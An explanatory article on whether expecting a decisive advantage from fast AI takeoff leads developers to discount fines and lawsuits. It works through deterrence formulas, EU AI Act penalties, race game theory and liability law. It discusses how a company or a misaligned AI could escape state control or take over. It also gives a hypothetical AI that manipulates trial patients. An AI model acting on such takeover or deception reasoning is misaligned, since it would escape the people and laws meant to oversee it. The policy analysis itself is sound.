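# Expected decisive advantage as a reason for AI developers to discount future regulation

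## How future penalties work and what a decisive advantage is

Expected decisive advantage is a proposed reason why companies that build artificial intelligence might disregard the threat of future regulation. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, faces fines, lawsuits and new laws like any other large business. These threats affect what it does now only to the extent that it expects someone to carry them out. If its managers believe that AI will soon advance so quickly that their company will hold more power than any government, a penalty due in five years should have little effect on what they do this year.

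The argument combines two lines of work that developed separately. Economists have long studied how the prospect of punishment changes behaviour, and philosophers and AI researchers have asked what happens if one actor gains a large lead over everyone else.

### Deterrence by a future sanction

Deterrence is the effect of an expected future sanction on conduct today. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats lawbreaking as a choice like any other. In his account, a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from any other use of his time and resources. The state can make an offence no longer worthwhile by raising either the chance of conviction or the severity of the punishment. Becker also reported a common view among people with judicial experience that a change in the chance of conviction deters more than a change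 in the punishment.

For a company that cares only about money, the comparison fits on one line. Suppose that breaking a rule would earn or save the company an amount G. The sanction is S, the chance that the company ends up paying it is p, the payment falls due t years later, and the company discounts future money at a rate r a year. Breaking the rule pays if

G > p × S / (1 + r)^t

With a $2 billion fine, a 50% chance of paying it, a four-year delay and a 10% discount rate, the right-hand side of the formula is about $680 million, so the fine deters only breaches worth less than that. Halving the chance of payment cuts the figure to about $340 million, and then doubling the fine to $4 billion brings it back to $680 million. Doubling only the delay, to eight years, reduces the original figure to about $470 million. The formula probably understates how far companies comply, because it omits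 habit, conscience and concern for their reputation.

The dispute over decisive advantage is mostly about p. Becker defined p as the share of offences that end in conviction, which in his model a state can raise by spending more on police and courts. For a fine on a company, p is the probability that an official notices the breach and proves it, that the decision survives in court, and that somebody can then make the company pay. Bankruptcy aside, that last step is so nearly certain in ordinary cases that Becker's basic model has no separate term for it.

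### What a fine amounts to today

The European Union's AI Act contains some of the largest penalties in current law. Article 101 covers general-purpose models, such as those that run chatbots and coding assistants. Under the July 2026 consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission, the EU's executive, may fine the provider of such a model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, for instance by breaking the Act's rules, supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model for evaluation. Article 99, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* reproduces, allows fines of up to 7% of turnover or €35 million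 for practices that the Act bans.

A developer with revenue of $65 billion a year would face a maximum penalty of $1.95 billion under the 3% rule. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, the run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was about $71 billion at the end of September 2026 and $81 billion a month later. Three per cent of $81 billion is $2.4 billion.

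The Act bases the maximum fine on the previous year's revenue rather than the run rate, which makes the ceiling much lower for a company growing this fast. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic booked revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025, so a fine decided in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million, or about fifteen hours of sales at October's rate. For a decision in 2027, the base would be 2026 revenue, which had reached $33.24 billion after nine months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A final quarter at October's pace would bring that revenue to about $53 billion and the ceiling to $1.6 billion.

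Anthropic could easily pay even a $2 billion fine. The Tech Portal puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.8 billion at the end of September. It values the company at about $1.5 trillion, based on the price of the November share offering and counting shares that the company may still have to issue. The fine would equal 1.5% of the cash and a little over 0.1% of the value. A manager who thought that breaking a rule would secure a lasting lead over rivals might regard the fine as a business expense.

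Payment would also come late. The Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply before it decides, and the Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Delay normally weakens a sanction, as the formula shows, but here it can strengthen it because the ceiling on the fine rises with turnover. If turnover grows more than elevenfold in a year, waiting a year raises the ceiling far more than any ordinary discount rate lowers its present value. Slow enforcement therefore does not by itself give a fast-growing developer a reason to disregard a fine, but it does if the chance that nobody will be able to collect is also growing while the regulator works.

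### After-the-fact sanctions and advance rules

After-the-fact sanctions include fines under Article 101, damages awards, prosecutions and new rules that a state adopts in response to conduct or harm. Advance rules, such as requirements for licences, tests and on-site inspectors, bind a developer before it trains or releases a model.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed advance rules based on the approach of the American aviation regulator. A qualified third party would have to test models above a certain threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other dangers. The government could block a release if the tests showed unacceptable risk. Amodei contrasted this with the transparency-focused laws that Anthropic had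 supported until then in California, New York and Illinois. Those laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents, but let the company decide whether to release a model.

The two classes overlap more than their names suggest, because an advance rule is binding only if developers who ignore it face a penalty. They differ in when the state confronts the company. A state that refuses permission for a release acts against the company at its current strength, while a state that sues for damages may act years later, when that strength may have changed. In most industries this timing matters little, since a carmaker will be about as subject to the courts in five years as it is now. It matters for AI only if a developer could become vastly stronger in the meantime, and the remaining terms describe how that might happen.

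### Takeoff, recursive self-improvement and decisive advantage

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less. It does not require a single sudden breakthrough, since smooth progress can also be very quick.

The mechanism people usually have in mind is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning in a survey of expert opinion. At present, the abilities of human researchers limit the pace of progress. Once AI systems can do most or all of the research, the pace would depend on the abilities of the best systems, so each improvement would bring the next one sooner. Shortages of chips or energy might slow progress, but AI might also ease them by speeding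 up the design and production of better chips. Whoever enters this stage first, even by a small margin, would then draw further ahead.

A small lead could matter a great deal if progress accelerates. If two developers' systems double in ability every twelve months and one developer is three months ahead, the leader's systems are always about 1.2 times as capable. Suppose instead that each doubling takes half as long as the one before: twelve months, then six, three, one and a half, and so on. When the leader completes its fifth doubling, a little over 23 months in, the follower is still partway through its third. The leader is still three months ahead, but its systems are now nearly five times as capable, and the ratio is rising steeply. The example assumes that the follower cannot copy, steal or buy what the leader has, and that hardware never holds the leader back. Both assumptions are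 open to serious doubt, and the outcome also depends heavily on how long leads between real companies last.

The end point of such a process is a decisive advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" and defined it as superiority, in technology and other respects, great enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, 2019). A company that only wants to be beyond the reach of fines needs less than that. It needs a lead in technology and other power large enough that no rival or government can overrule it. From here on, "decisive advantage" has this weaker meaning.

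A lead in AI does not by itself give a developer power over a government. Amadori and colleagues list the means that people who expect a lead to bring such power usually cite: new weapons, defences that could stop a nuclear strike, cyberattacks that could disable an opponent's capacity to retaliate, coordinated drone swarms, and automated industry that multiplies production. They call this view the dominance doctrine. Much of the writing behind it concerns rivalry between superpowers, which already have armies and territory, whereas a company would start without them.

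Many experts reject the dominance doctrine. Amadori and colleagues describe two alternatives. Supporters of the extinction doctrine accept the forecast of rapid progress but expect humans, including the developers, to lose control of the resulting systems. Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over a large share of human work without overturning the existing economic and political order. A developer that holds the replacement view has reason to take fines seriously, because it expects the courts and treasuries of 2035 to work much like today's.

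### How much AI research AI does now

Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on how much of the research one requires AI to do. In September 2026 Anthropic published its own measure, which found that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). In its post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share for February at under 1% and said it had used its own models to make the ratings. Claude worked under human supervision, and none of the work counted as fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026). The same article reports the sceptical view of the investor Ben Horowitz that four conditions for models to build improved successors remain unmet.

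METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants. It warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the gains, though the index could understate them if AI comes to automate more of the research. Outsiders cannot settle how large the gains are, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR thought most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted much of the analysis but wrote, in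 a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the work.

Doubling the pace turns a two-year programme into a one-year programme, which is still much slower than a takeoff in months. A doubling is also what one would expect early in such a takeoff, but the same figures would fit a one-off gain that later levels out. A developer can reasonably interpret them either way, and how well future penalties deter it depends on its interpretation.

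A developer that expects to lead a fast takeoff may have little reason to fear a sanction that would come afterwards. In Becker's terms, the expectation lowers p, the probability of punishment, and if p reaches zero, a $2 trillion fine deters no more than a $2 billion fine. Few managers can be certain of this outcome, so it matters how strong the belief must be before it changes what a company does, and whether a government can weaken it now.

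## The argument step by step, with numbers

Askell and two colleagues, who all listed OpenAI as an affiliation, set out the core of the argument in 2019. They considered discontinuous progress, in which a sudden leap brings the equivalent of many years of earlier progress and leaves the next best system years behind. They gave the example of a company whose tools for cyberattack and defence were more than a decade ahead of everyone else's. In that situation, they thought, market forces and liability law might do little to encourage safe development. A court can make a company pay for an accident only if the accident was not a catastrophe, the law has kept up with the technology, and someone can enforce the judgment. They suggested that measures taken before any harm, such as industry self-regulation or international oversight, might therefore work better than penalties afterwards.

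Two footnotes widen the argument. Very rapid but continuous progress could have the same effect, even if no company were far ahead of the others, because regulation and liability might be too slow. A developer could therefore discount a fine just because it expects the courts to be hopelessly behind by the time the case comes up.

Askell and colleagues gave the point a few paragraphs and no numbers. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

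1. The developer expects a fast takeoff.
2. It expects the takeoff to put someone (itself, a rival or an AI system) beyond the reach of the state.
3. The sanction for what it does now would fall due after that.
4. It has no other strong reason to comply.

If all four hold, the threat of a sanction gives the developer no reason to behave differently today. A company that wrongly expects to become too powerful for the state to punish will break rules as readily as one that expects this correctly. The state can still punish the mistaken company, but too late to prevent the harm.

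### How well the premises hold

The argument depends on whether the developer expects a decisive advantage before the regulator can collect a fine, and a fast takeoff is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. If collecting a fine takes four years, a three-year takeoff that starts at the same time lets the developer escape it, just as a three-month one would. But a developer that expects a three-month takeoff no earlier than 2040 still has reason to fear a fine due in 2030. Speed matters mainly because a fast takeoff leaves the state little time to notice and respond.

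The idea that a winner might escape the law also appears in work on contracts. The "windfall clause" is a proposed promise by AI companies to give away part of any extremely large future profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) lists the obvious worry that a company with such profits may also gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings, and so break its promise. The same worry applies to fines, which also depend on a court that can compel payment.

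It is less clear that anyone will reach that position. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that very advanced AI might dominate today's systems without dominating a competitor that is only slightly behind. The leader might need to be at level 30 on some scale of capability while everyone else is at level 15, and competitors can prevent that by copying its models, stealing them or sabotaging its data centres. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. These are good reasons to doubt that one developer will gain a large lead over its rivals, though the figures describe ordinary progress and might not apply to a takeoff. They are weaker evidence that governments will keep up, since several evenly matched companies could all advance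 faster than the courts can act. Whether a company could overpower its own government, with its police and army, is a separate question.

The premise about timing holds for only some sanctions. A court order to halt a release can take effect in days, but lawsuits over damage take years. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a LessWrong post that summarises a law review article, points out that courts cannot announce their policy in advance. They can only decide cases as they arrive, so in a very fast takeoff the early cases would not be decided in time to show companies what to expect. A legislature could remove that uncertainty by stating the rules beforehand, but this would not make damages awards arrive any sooner.

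A commenter on the post worried that an offending company might gain control of the future before the courts had resolved a huge and complicated case. The post's author accepted a narrower version of this worry, replying that liability works badly when decision-makers expect few "warning shots", the smaller accidents that come before a large one. Small accidents lead to early lawsuits, with payments due while courts still work normally. A developer that expects several such accidents before takeoff has to take those lawsuits seriously, whatever it believes about the years after.

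The premise that the developer has no other reason to comply is the least realistic of the four. Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers only to analyse a worst case, and they say they do not find that picture plausible. They list other motives, including customers who pay more for safer products, reputation, and the wish of managers and staff not to hurt people. Some of these motives weaken along with the fear of the law. A good reputation is valuable because of later sales, so it matters less to a developer that expects to stop needing customers in three years. Conscience does not depend on such a forecast, and the risk of losing staff mostly does not either, because an engineer who objects can resign immediately.

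A developer's own fear of disaster may not be enough to hold it back. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the podcast AXRP, the interviewer summarized Weil's view as the standard objection: destroying the world is much worse for the world than for the company that does it. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that in a race the fear can have no effect on the decision. Suppose that winning is worth $1 trillion, deployment costs $100 billion, and there is a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost each competitor $10 trillion, whoever deploys. The company that goes first expects to gain $900 billion from the prize, but loses $1 trillion in expected disaster costs and $100 billion in deployment costs, for a net loss of $200 billion. The company that waits wins nothing and still bears the $1 trillion in expected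 disaster costs. Going first is therefore better by $800 billion, and the difference would be the same if the disaster were ten times as costly, because both companies would bear the extra cost.

Tan's result assumes that the rival will deploy anyway and at the same risk. A developer whose restraint would lead others to hold back, or whose delay would make the technology safer, has good reason to weigh the cost of a disaster. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which the players choose before the race starts. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. But if a developer puts its own chance of causing a disaster at 10% and its rival's at 15%, each extra trillion dollars of feared damage adds $50 billion to the expected benefit of going first. So fear of disaster is a real motive, but it does not reliably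 lead a company to obey safety rules.

### The expected sanction

The formula for a company that weighs a breach in money can now include the loss of enforcement. Let q be the chance, as the developer sees it, that no state can enforce the sanction when it falls due. The ability to collect now belongs to q, so p covers only the earlier steps, up to a win in court, provided that the state is still able to act. With the sanction S, the discount rate r and the delay t as before,

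expected sanction = p × (1 − q) × S / (1 + r)^t

Breaking the rule still pays if the gain, G, is larger than this.

Even with q at zero, p is well below one. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, frontier developers already owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, and so have considerable exposure under ordinary tort law. But plaintiffs have difficulty proving carelessness. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says that courts are unlikely under current law to make AI companies pay without such proof, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. The plaintiff has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and according to the LessWrong post, not building the system doesn't count as one. A p of 50%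 is therefore a convenient round figure and may be too high.

All the figures in this section are illustrative. Nobody has measured q, and managers who disregard a regulator probably do not calculate it precisely. The table below uses a $2 billion fine and a 50% chance that the authorities win their case.

| q | Expected fine, ignoring delay | Expected fine if due in four years, at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
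| 0 | $1 billion | $683 million |
| 0.1 | $900 million | $615 million |
| 0.5 | $500 million | $342 million |
| 0.9 | $100 million | $68 million |

The fine's deterrent effect falls in proportion to q. A manager who sees a 10% chance that the law will be powerless should be nearly as careful as one who has never considered the possibility. Only a manager who thinks enforcement is almost certain to collapse can treat the fine as negligible.

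The table uses the same q whatever the delay, but a developer that expects rapid progress would presumably assign a higher q to a fine due in eight years than to one due next year. Suppose the developer thinks that each year, if the state can still enforce the law, there is a 10% chance it loses that power. Then q is 0.1 for a fine due in one year, 0.34 for four years and 0.57 for eight. After discounting at 10% a year, the expected fine is $818 million, $448 million and $201 million respectively. The yearly risk therefore has the same effect as raising the company's discount rate from 10% to about 22%.

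*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of arithmetic to reassure companies that might sign the pledge it proposes. Its example is a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion in profit in 2060. If that happened, the company would owe good causes about $488 billion every year for ever. Discounted at 10% a year and weighted by the 1% chance, that obligation has an expected cost today of less than $1 billion. The same reasoning makes a distant and improbable penalty easy to ignore.

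### Comparing the sanction with the prize

Suppose the developer that wins the race gains $1 trillion, and cutting some precaution raises a company's chance of winning by one percentage point. The extra point is worth $10 billion, ten times the expected fine at q = 0. With a 50% chance of conviction, the fine would have to be $20 billion to deter this breach, and only a company with a turnover of at least about $667 billion could owe that much under the 3% limit in the EU's AI Act. If q were 0.9, the fine would have to be $200 billion.

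A developer in this position would break the rule even if it were sure that every court would still be working in 2040. The fine was too small from the start, so the developer's belief in a coming decisive advantage does not explain the breach. Tan reaches a similar conclusion about capital that a developer would have to deposit and could lose. If the alternative is losing the race and all control over events, forfeiting the deposit can be "a rational price to pay for total strategic dominance". A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee likewise thought that some liability made sense but would not solve the problem of incentives to race for superintelligence (evidence reproduced on openparliament.ca).

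But few rules lower a developer's chance of winning by a full percentage point. Publishing a safety policy or reporting an incident may hardly slow a developer at all. If skipping one of these duties added 0.01 percentage points to the chance of winning, the gain would be $100 million, and the $2 billion fine would deter the breach until q reached 0.9. The existing fines are therefore less futile than they seem in the trillion-dollar comparison, because they can still deter breaches of rules that barely slow developers.

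More generally, if the gain and the sanction arrive at about the same time, a breach pays when q exceeds 1 − G / (p × S). The next table applies this formula to the fine and to a far harsher sanction, the loss of a $1 trillion company's entire value. Both cases assume a 50% chance that the authorities win.

| Sanction | Gain in the chance of winning | Value of the gain | Breach pays if q is above |
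|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion fine | 0.01 points | $100 million | 0.9 |
| $2 billion fine | 1 point | $10 billion | pays even at q = 0 |
| Loss of the $1 trillion company | 1 point | $10 billion | 0.98 |
| Loss of the $1 trillion company | 10 points | $100 billion | 0.8 |

At q = 0 the expected loss from forfeiture is $500 billion. Ignoring that loss for a one-point gain makes sense only if the developer thinks it at least 98% likely that no state will be able to act. Few people claim that much confidence about anything to do with AI. Even a precaution that requires giving up ten points, an extraordinary burden, is worth taking until q passes 0.8.

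The weakest assumption in the forfeiture example is the value of p. Governments seldom destroy their largest companies, so a manager might assume a chance closer to 5%. The expected loss is then $50 billion, a one-point gain is worthwhile once q is above 0.8, and a ten-point gain is worthwhile even at q = 0. The threat of forfeiture deters a developer only if it believes that the government would carry it out. Forfeiture also cannot take more than the company is worth, so the penalty is too small if the harm is larger than that.

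Belief in a coming decisive advantage thus changes a developer's conduct only if the sanction is large enough to deter it while the state keeps its power, and the developer's q is high enough to cancel that deterrence. q hardly matters when fines are small and shortcuts are valuable, and it has to be very high to matter when sanctions are heavy and complying costs little.

### The chance of escaping the law and the chance of winning

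The calculation so far has used two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The loss-of-enforcement probability, q, counts every way the state might lose power, but the developer gets the prize only if it wins itself. A developer could put q at 0.4, made up of a 5% chance that it wins, 15% that a rival company or foreign state does, 10% that an AI system escapes everyone's control, and 10% that a war or general breakdown leaves no working courts. Its expected sanction then falls by 40%, although it has only a 5% chance of becoming powerful.

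Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several such futures in their case against racing: takeover by a misaligned AI, a person or group that misuses AI to seize control, a preventive war between states, a cascade of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of decisions to machines. In most of these, no one would collect a fine from 2026. The developer would not get its trillion dollars in any of them, unless it is the one that seizes control.

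A manager who becomes pessimistic enough can therefore stop fearing punishment without any hope of winning. A company whose leaders expect a rival to win, or expect disaster, discounts fines just as an ambitious one does. Its temptation to break rules comes from how much the breach would raise its own chance of winning, and that increase may be tiny for a company far behind its rivals.

The developer's chance of winning and q can also move together. Suppose the developer breaches a rule by cutting a precaution, and this adds ten points to its chance of winning. If the extra wins come from futures in which the state would have kept control, the breach also raises q by ten points. The thresholds in the table apply to q after the breach. A developer that starts at q = 0.75 might think itself below the 0.8 limit, but the breach would raise q to 0.85 and so be worthwhile. If the extra wins come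 at the expense of a rival that would have escaped the state anyway, q does not change. Winning therefore removes little of the remaining legal risk for a developer that expects someone to outgrow the law in any case.

A very large lead also reduces the temptation to cut corners. Bova and colleagues explain a race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The model also includes enmity, which is 0.5 if a company thinks a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster. When all the companies know each other's capabilities, the winner chooses safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which in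 the model means an 80% chance of disaster. A leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses 0.8, and one that is at least 0.5 ahead chooses the maximum of 1, which means taking every precaution.

The model is simple and leaves out regulators, but it suggests that the developer most sure of its own decisive advantage need not be the most dangerous one. Such a company has less to fear from the law, but it also has more room to be careful. The greater danger is a close race in which every competitor thinks that one of them will soon be beyond the law and that a small shortcut may decide which. Askell and colleagues also consider it possible that AI development has no finish line. Developers would then have to keep working to stay ahead, and no single moment would give one of them the whole prize or end enforcement.

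### If takeoff makes the state stronger

The steps so far have assumed that the state keeps its present strength or loses it, but it could also become stronger. Amadori and colleagues cite a strategy paper by Hendrycks and others in which a state might gain a monopoly on advanced AI and be able to reshape world affairs on its own terms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a US national project that might try to obtain a decisive advantage. A government in that position would have more power over companies than it does now. For example, it could use AI to search a decade of a developer's internal messages for evidence of old breaches, a task that would now take a large team of lawyers years.

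Suppose that a developer sees a 30% chance that takeoff leaves the state powerless, a 30% chance that nothing changes, and a 40% chance that the state becomes much better at enforcement and wins its case 90% of the time. The $2 billion fine then has an expected value of

0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 × $2 billion + 0.4 × 0.9 × $2 billion = $1.02 billion

That is slightly more than the $1 billion the developer would expect if it foresaw no takeoff. If the stronger state also doubled its fines for the same conduct, the figure would be $1.74 billion. A developer that believes firmly in a fast takeoff may thus have at least as much to fear from the law as a sceptic does. The formula with q alone does not show this because it holds p and S constant whenever the state survives.

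The example depends on what a strengthened government would want to do. A state that owed its new power to a company's models might protect the company, particularly if it still needed the company to run them. Abiri describes governments that already give up safety rules because they believe this will help them beat a rival power. If the chance that the stronger state in the example brought and won its case were only 10%, the expected fine would fall to $380 million, even though the state had more power to punish than ever. A developer that expects to be on good terms with the victorious government may care little about its strength, while one that has made enemies there has a reason to keep careful records of its compliance.

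### The last round

Askell and colleagues observed that if AI progress is rapid, responsible development may resemble a one-shot game more than a repeated one, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. In a repeated game, players cooperate partly because others can retaliate in later rounds, which a one-shot game doesn't have.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing with payoffs for two developers, who each choose in every round whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. In a single round, each developer does better by racing, whether the other holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). So both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3.

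If the developers play ten rounds and both know that the tenth is the last, both race in the tenth because nobody can retaliate later. In the ninth, each knows that the other will race in the tenth regardless, so holding back can't earn future cooperation and both race then too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round and so on back to the first. Each developer ends up with 20 instead of the 30 it could have had by cooperating throughout.

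Because a takeoff has no announced date, the developers don't know which round will be the last. Suppose that after every round there is a chance c of another, and that a developer that catches its rival racing will race in every later round. If both always hold back, each gets 3 a round, an expected total of 3 / (1 − c). A developer that races at once gets 4 and then 2 a round, an expected total of 4 + 2c / (1 − c). Holding back is at least as good if c is 0.5 or more. If a round is a year, cooperation can survive as long as both developers think the chance of the game ending within the year is at most 50%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a race between two developers is worse than its supporters suppose, and they lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. In that case c needs to be only one third.

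A 10% yearly chance that takeoff ends the game therefore does not make cooperation unravel, though an announcement that it will happen next spring might. People also cooperate more than the strict theory predicts. In a 1950 experiment, two academics playing a hundred rounds of a similar game for small sums often cooperated. Askell and colleagues warn that single-round models are more likely to produce too much pessimism about races than too much optimism. Nobody knows whether companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake would cooperate as readily as the two academics did.

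The last round works somewhat differently between a developer and a regulator. Prosecuting a powerful company is expensive, and part of the benefit is that the company and its competitors learn what to expect in later years. A regulator that foresaw no later years would lose that part of the benefit, and a developer that knew this might doubt that the case would ever come. That doubt could spread to earlier years, as it does between two developers, but less far, because officials often have a legal duty to enforce the rules and the treasury keeps the money from fines. A penalty that the state can impose and collect within the same round also works without a future relationship. Voluntary commitments lack these protections, because a company that keeps a promise to a government or a rival mainly to be trusted next year has little reason to keep it in a year that it believes to be the last.

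## Other reasons a penalty may not deter: bankruptcy, catastrophe and delay

A developer can disregard a fine without expecting anyone to become more powerful than the state. It may expect to owe more than it could ever pay, a disaster that leaves no working court, or the law to act only after the harm. An outsider who saw a company cutting corners could not tell which of these beliefs explained it, or whether the company expected a decisive advantage. The distinction matters because a remedy that works against one belief can be useless against another.

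### A company that cannot pay

A judgment-proof company is one that could not pay all the damages it might owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this changes behaviour. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost $100,000 exactly like one that would cost $30,000, because he loses everything in either case. In Shavell's model, a company chooses the amount of care, x, that minimises

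x + a(x) × L

where a(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care and L is what the company would lose. If the company can pay for all the harm, L is the full harm. Otherwise L is only what the company owns.

Suppose that a company worth $1 billion could cause an accident that does $10 billion of harm, and that courts would hold it liable. Spending $100 million on safety reduces the chance of an accident to 1%, and each halving of that budget doubles the chance. A $100 million budget minimizes the total of safety spending and expected harm. But the company can lose only $1 billion, so it minimizes its own expected costs by spending about $32 million, which more than triples the chance of an accident, to 3.2%.

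The company will also accept projects it should refuse. Safety spending and expected losses cost it about $63 million in all, so it would accept a project that earned $150 million. Even with the full safety budget, that project would cost society $200 million, half in safety spending and half in expected harm. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

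The company in the example faced strict liability, so it had to pay for any harm it caused, however careful it was. Shavell found the problem milder under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care is not liable. A company worth $1 billion would still cut corners, since that would cost it $63 million and proper care would cost $100 million. But it would spend the full $100 million once its assets passed $2.5 billion, compared with $10 billion under strict liability.

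Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), applies this to AI. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, the extra precautions might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, which would save it from bankruptcy. This advantage is uncertain, because *On the Judgment Proof Problem* ranks strict liability above negligence when care requires money rather than effort, and most of what a developer does for safety costs money.

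The largest developers are much richer than the company in the example. Anthropic's $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments would cover about 13,000 deaths at $10 million each, roughly the figure US regulatory agencies use. Its market value is more than ten times its cash and short-term investments, but a disaster on that scale would probably wipe out much of it before anyone could collect.

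Insurance adds little deterrence. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told AXRP that current policies tend to cap coverage at around $10 billion, or about 1,000 deaths. Companies may not want the cover anyway. If the person with $30,000 insured himself for $100,000, seven tenths of his premium would pay for losses that he would otherwise leave to his victims. Insurance can also make a company less careful if the insurer cannot see how it behaves. Shavell's utility, for example, might train its operators less well once someone else bore the loss. An insurer of AI developers would have the same problem, since nobody can yet reliably measure how dangerous a new model is.

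A judgment-proof developer stops fearing a larger penalty once it believes that the harm could exceed its assets. It doesn't have to expect the state's power to change, and it loses everything if the harm occurs. The state can respond by requiring the developer to put more at stake, such as through a bond or insurance, or by setting safety rules directly. Shavell adds criminal penalties, because prison can deter people who have little money to lose.

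### Harm that no court can compensate

Weil calls harm that no lawsuit can make good "practically non-compensable." He includes human extinction, disasters that stop the legal system from working, and harm too large for any company or insurer to pay for. A million deaths at $10 million each would come to $10 trillion. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a company that would go bankrupt well before owing that much has no financial reason to care whether one million people die or two million.

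A disaster too large for the developer to pay for is Shavell's judgment-proof problem on a larger scale, and a big enough bond would in theory solve it. But if the disaster caused extinction or the collapse of the courts, even a developer with unlimited money would escape payment. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem and notes that governments cannot pay for an existential catastrophe either.

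A developer in this position believes that its own system or someone else's may cause such a disaster, and expects to suffer along with everyone else. Punishment after the event is useless here. Yet when California was considering a bill on frontier AI in 2024, Anthropic told legislators that it favoured "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" over enforcement before any harm occurred. Weil replied that this could not address extinction, a risk that Anthropic's chief executive had publicly called a global priority.

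### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's answer is to make developers pay for the catastrophe in advance, through lawsuits over smaller accidents. He would use punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation for the plaintiff's injury, where an AI system has done limited harm in a way that could easily have gone much worse. In his example, a system running a clinical trial fails to recruit enough patients honestly and manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer serious side effects and sue. The developer was lucky that the system's dishonesty came to light in a drug trial rather than in something deadlier.

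Each plaintiff would receive a share of the expected cost of the disasters that did not happen:

punitive award = N × (plaintiff's injury / total compensable injuries) × relevance

N is the size of the uninsurable harm multiplied by its probability, as the developer should have estimated them when it trained and released the system. Relevance measures how much precautions against this injury would also have reduced the larger danger, compared with the average case.

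On AXRP, Weil imagined a system that has a 0.01% chance of causing a million deaths and a 0.0001% chance of causing human extinction. At $10 million a life, the first risk has an expected cost of $1 billion. The second has an expected cost of $80 billion, counting only the eight billion people now alive, so the total, N, is $81 billion. If the trial's victims suffered $100 million of injuries in total, a patient with $1 million of injuries and average relevance would receive $810 million in punitive damages. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes sending part of such awards to an AI safety fund, which would require legislation.

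Under the formula, a developer gains little by preventing only some of the small, embarrassing failures. Doing so would reduce ordinary compensation, but N would stay the same and fall on the remaining cases. If the developer prevented every small failure, however, it would owe nothing, even if the risk of catastrophe had not changed.

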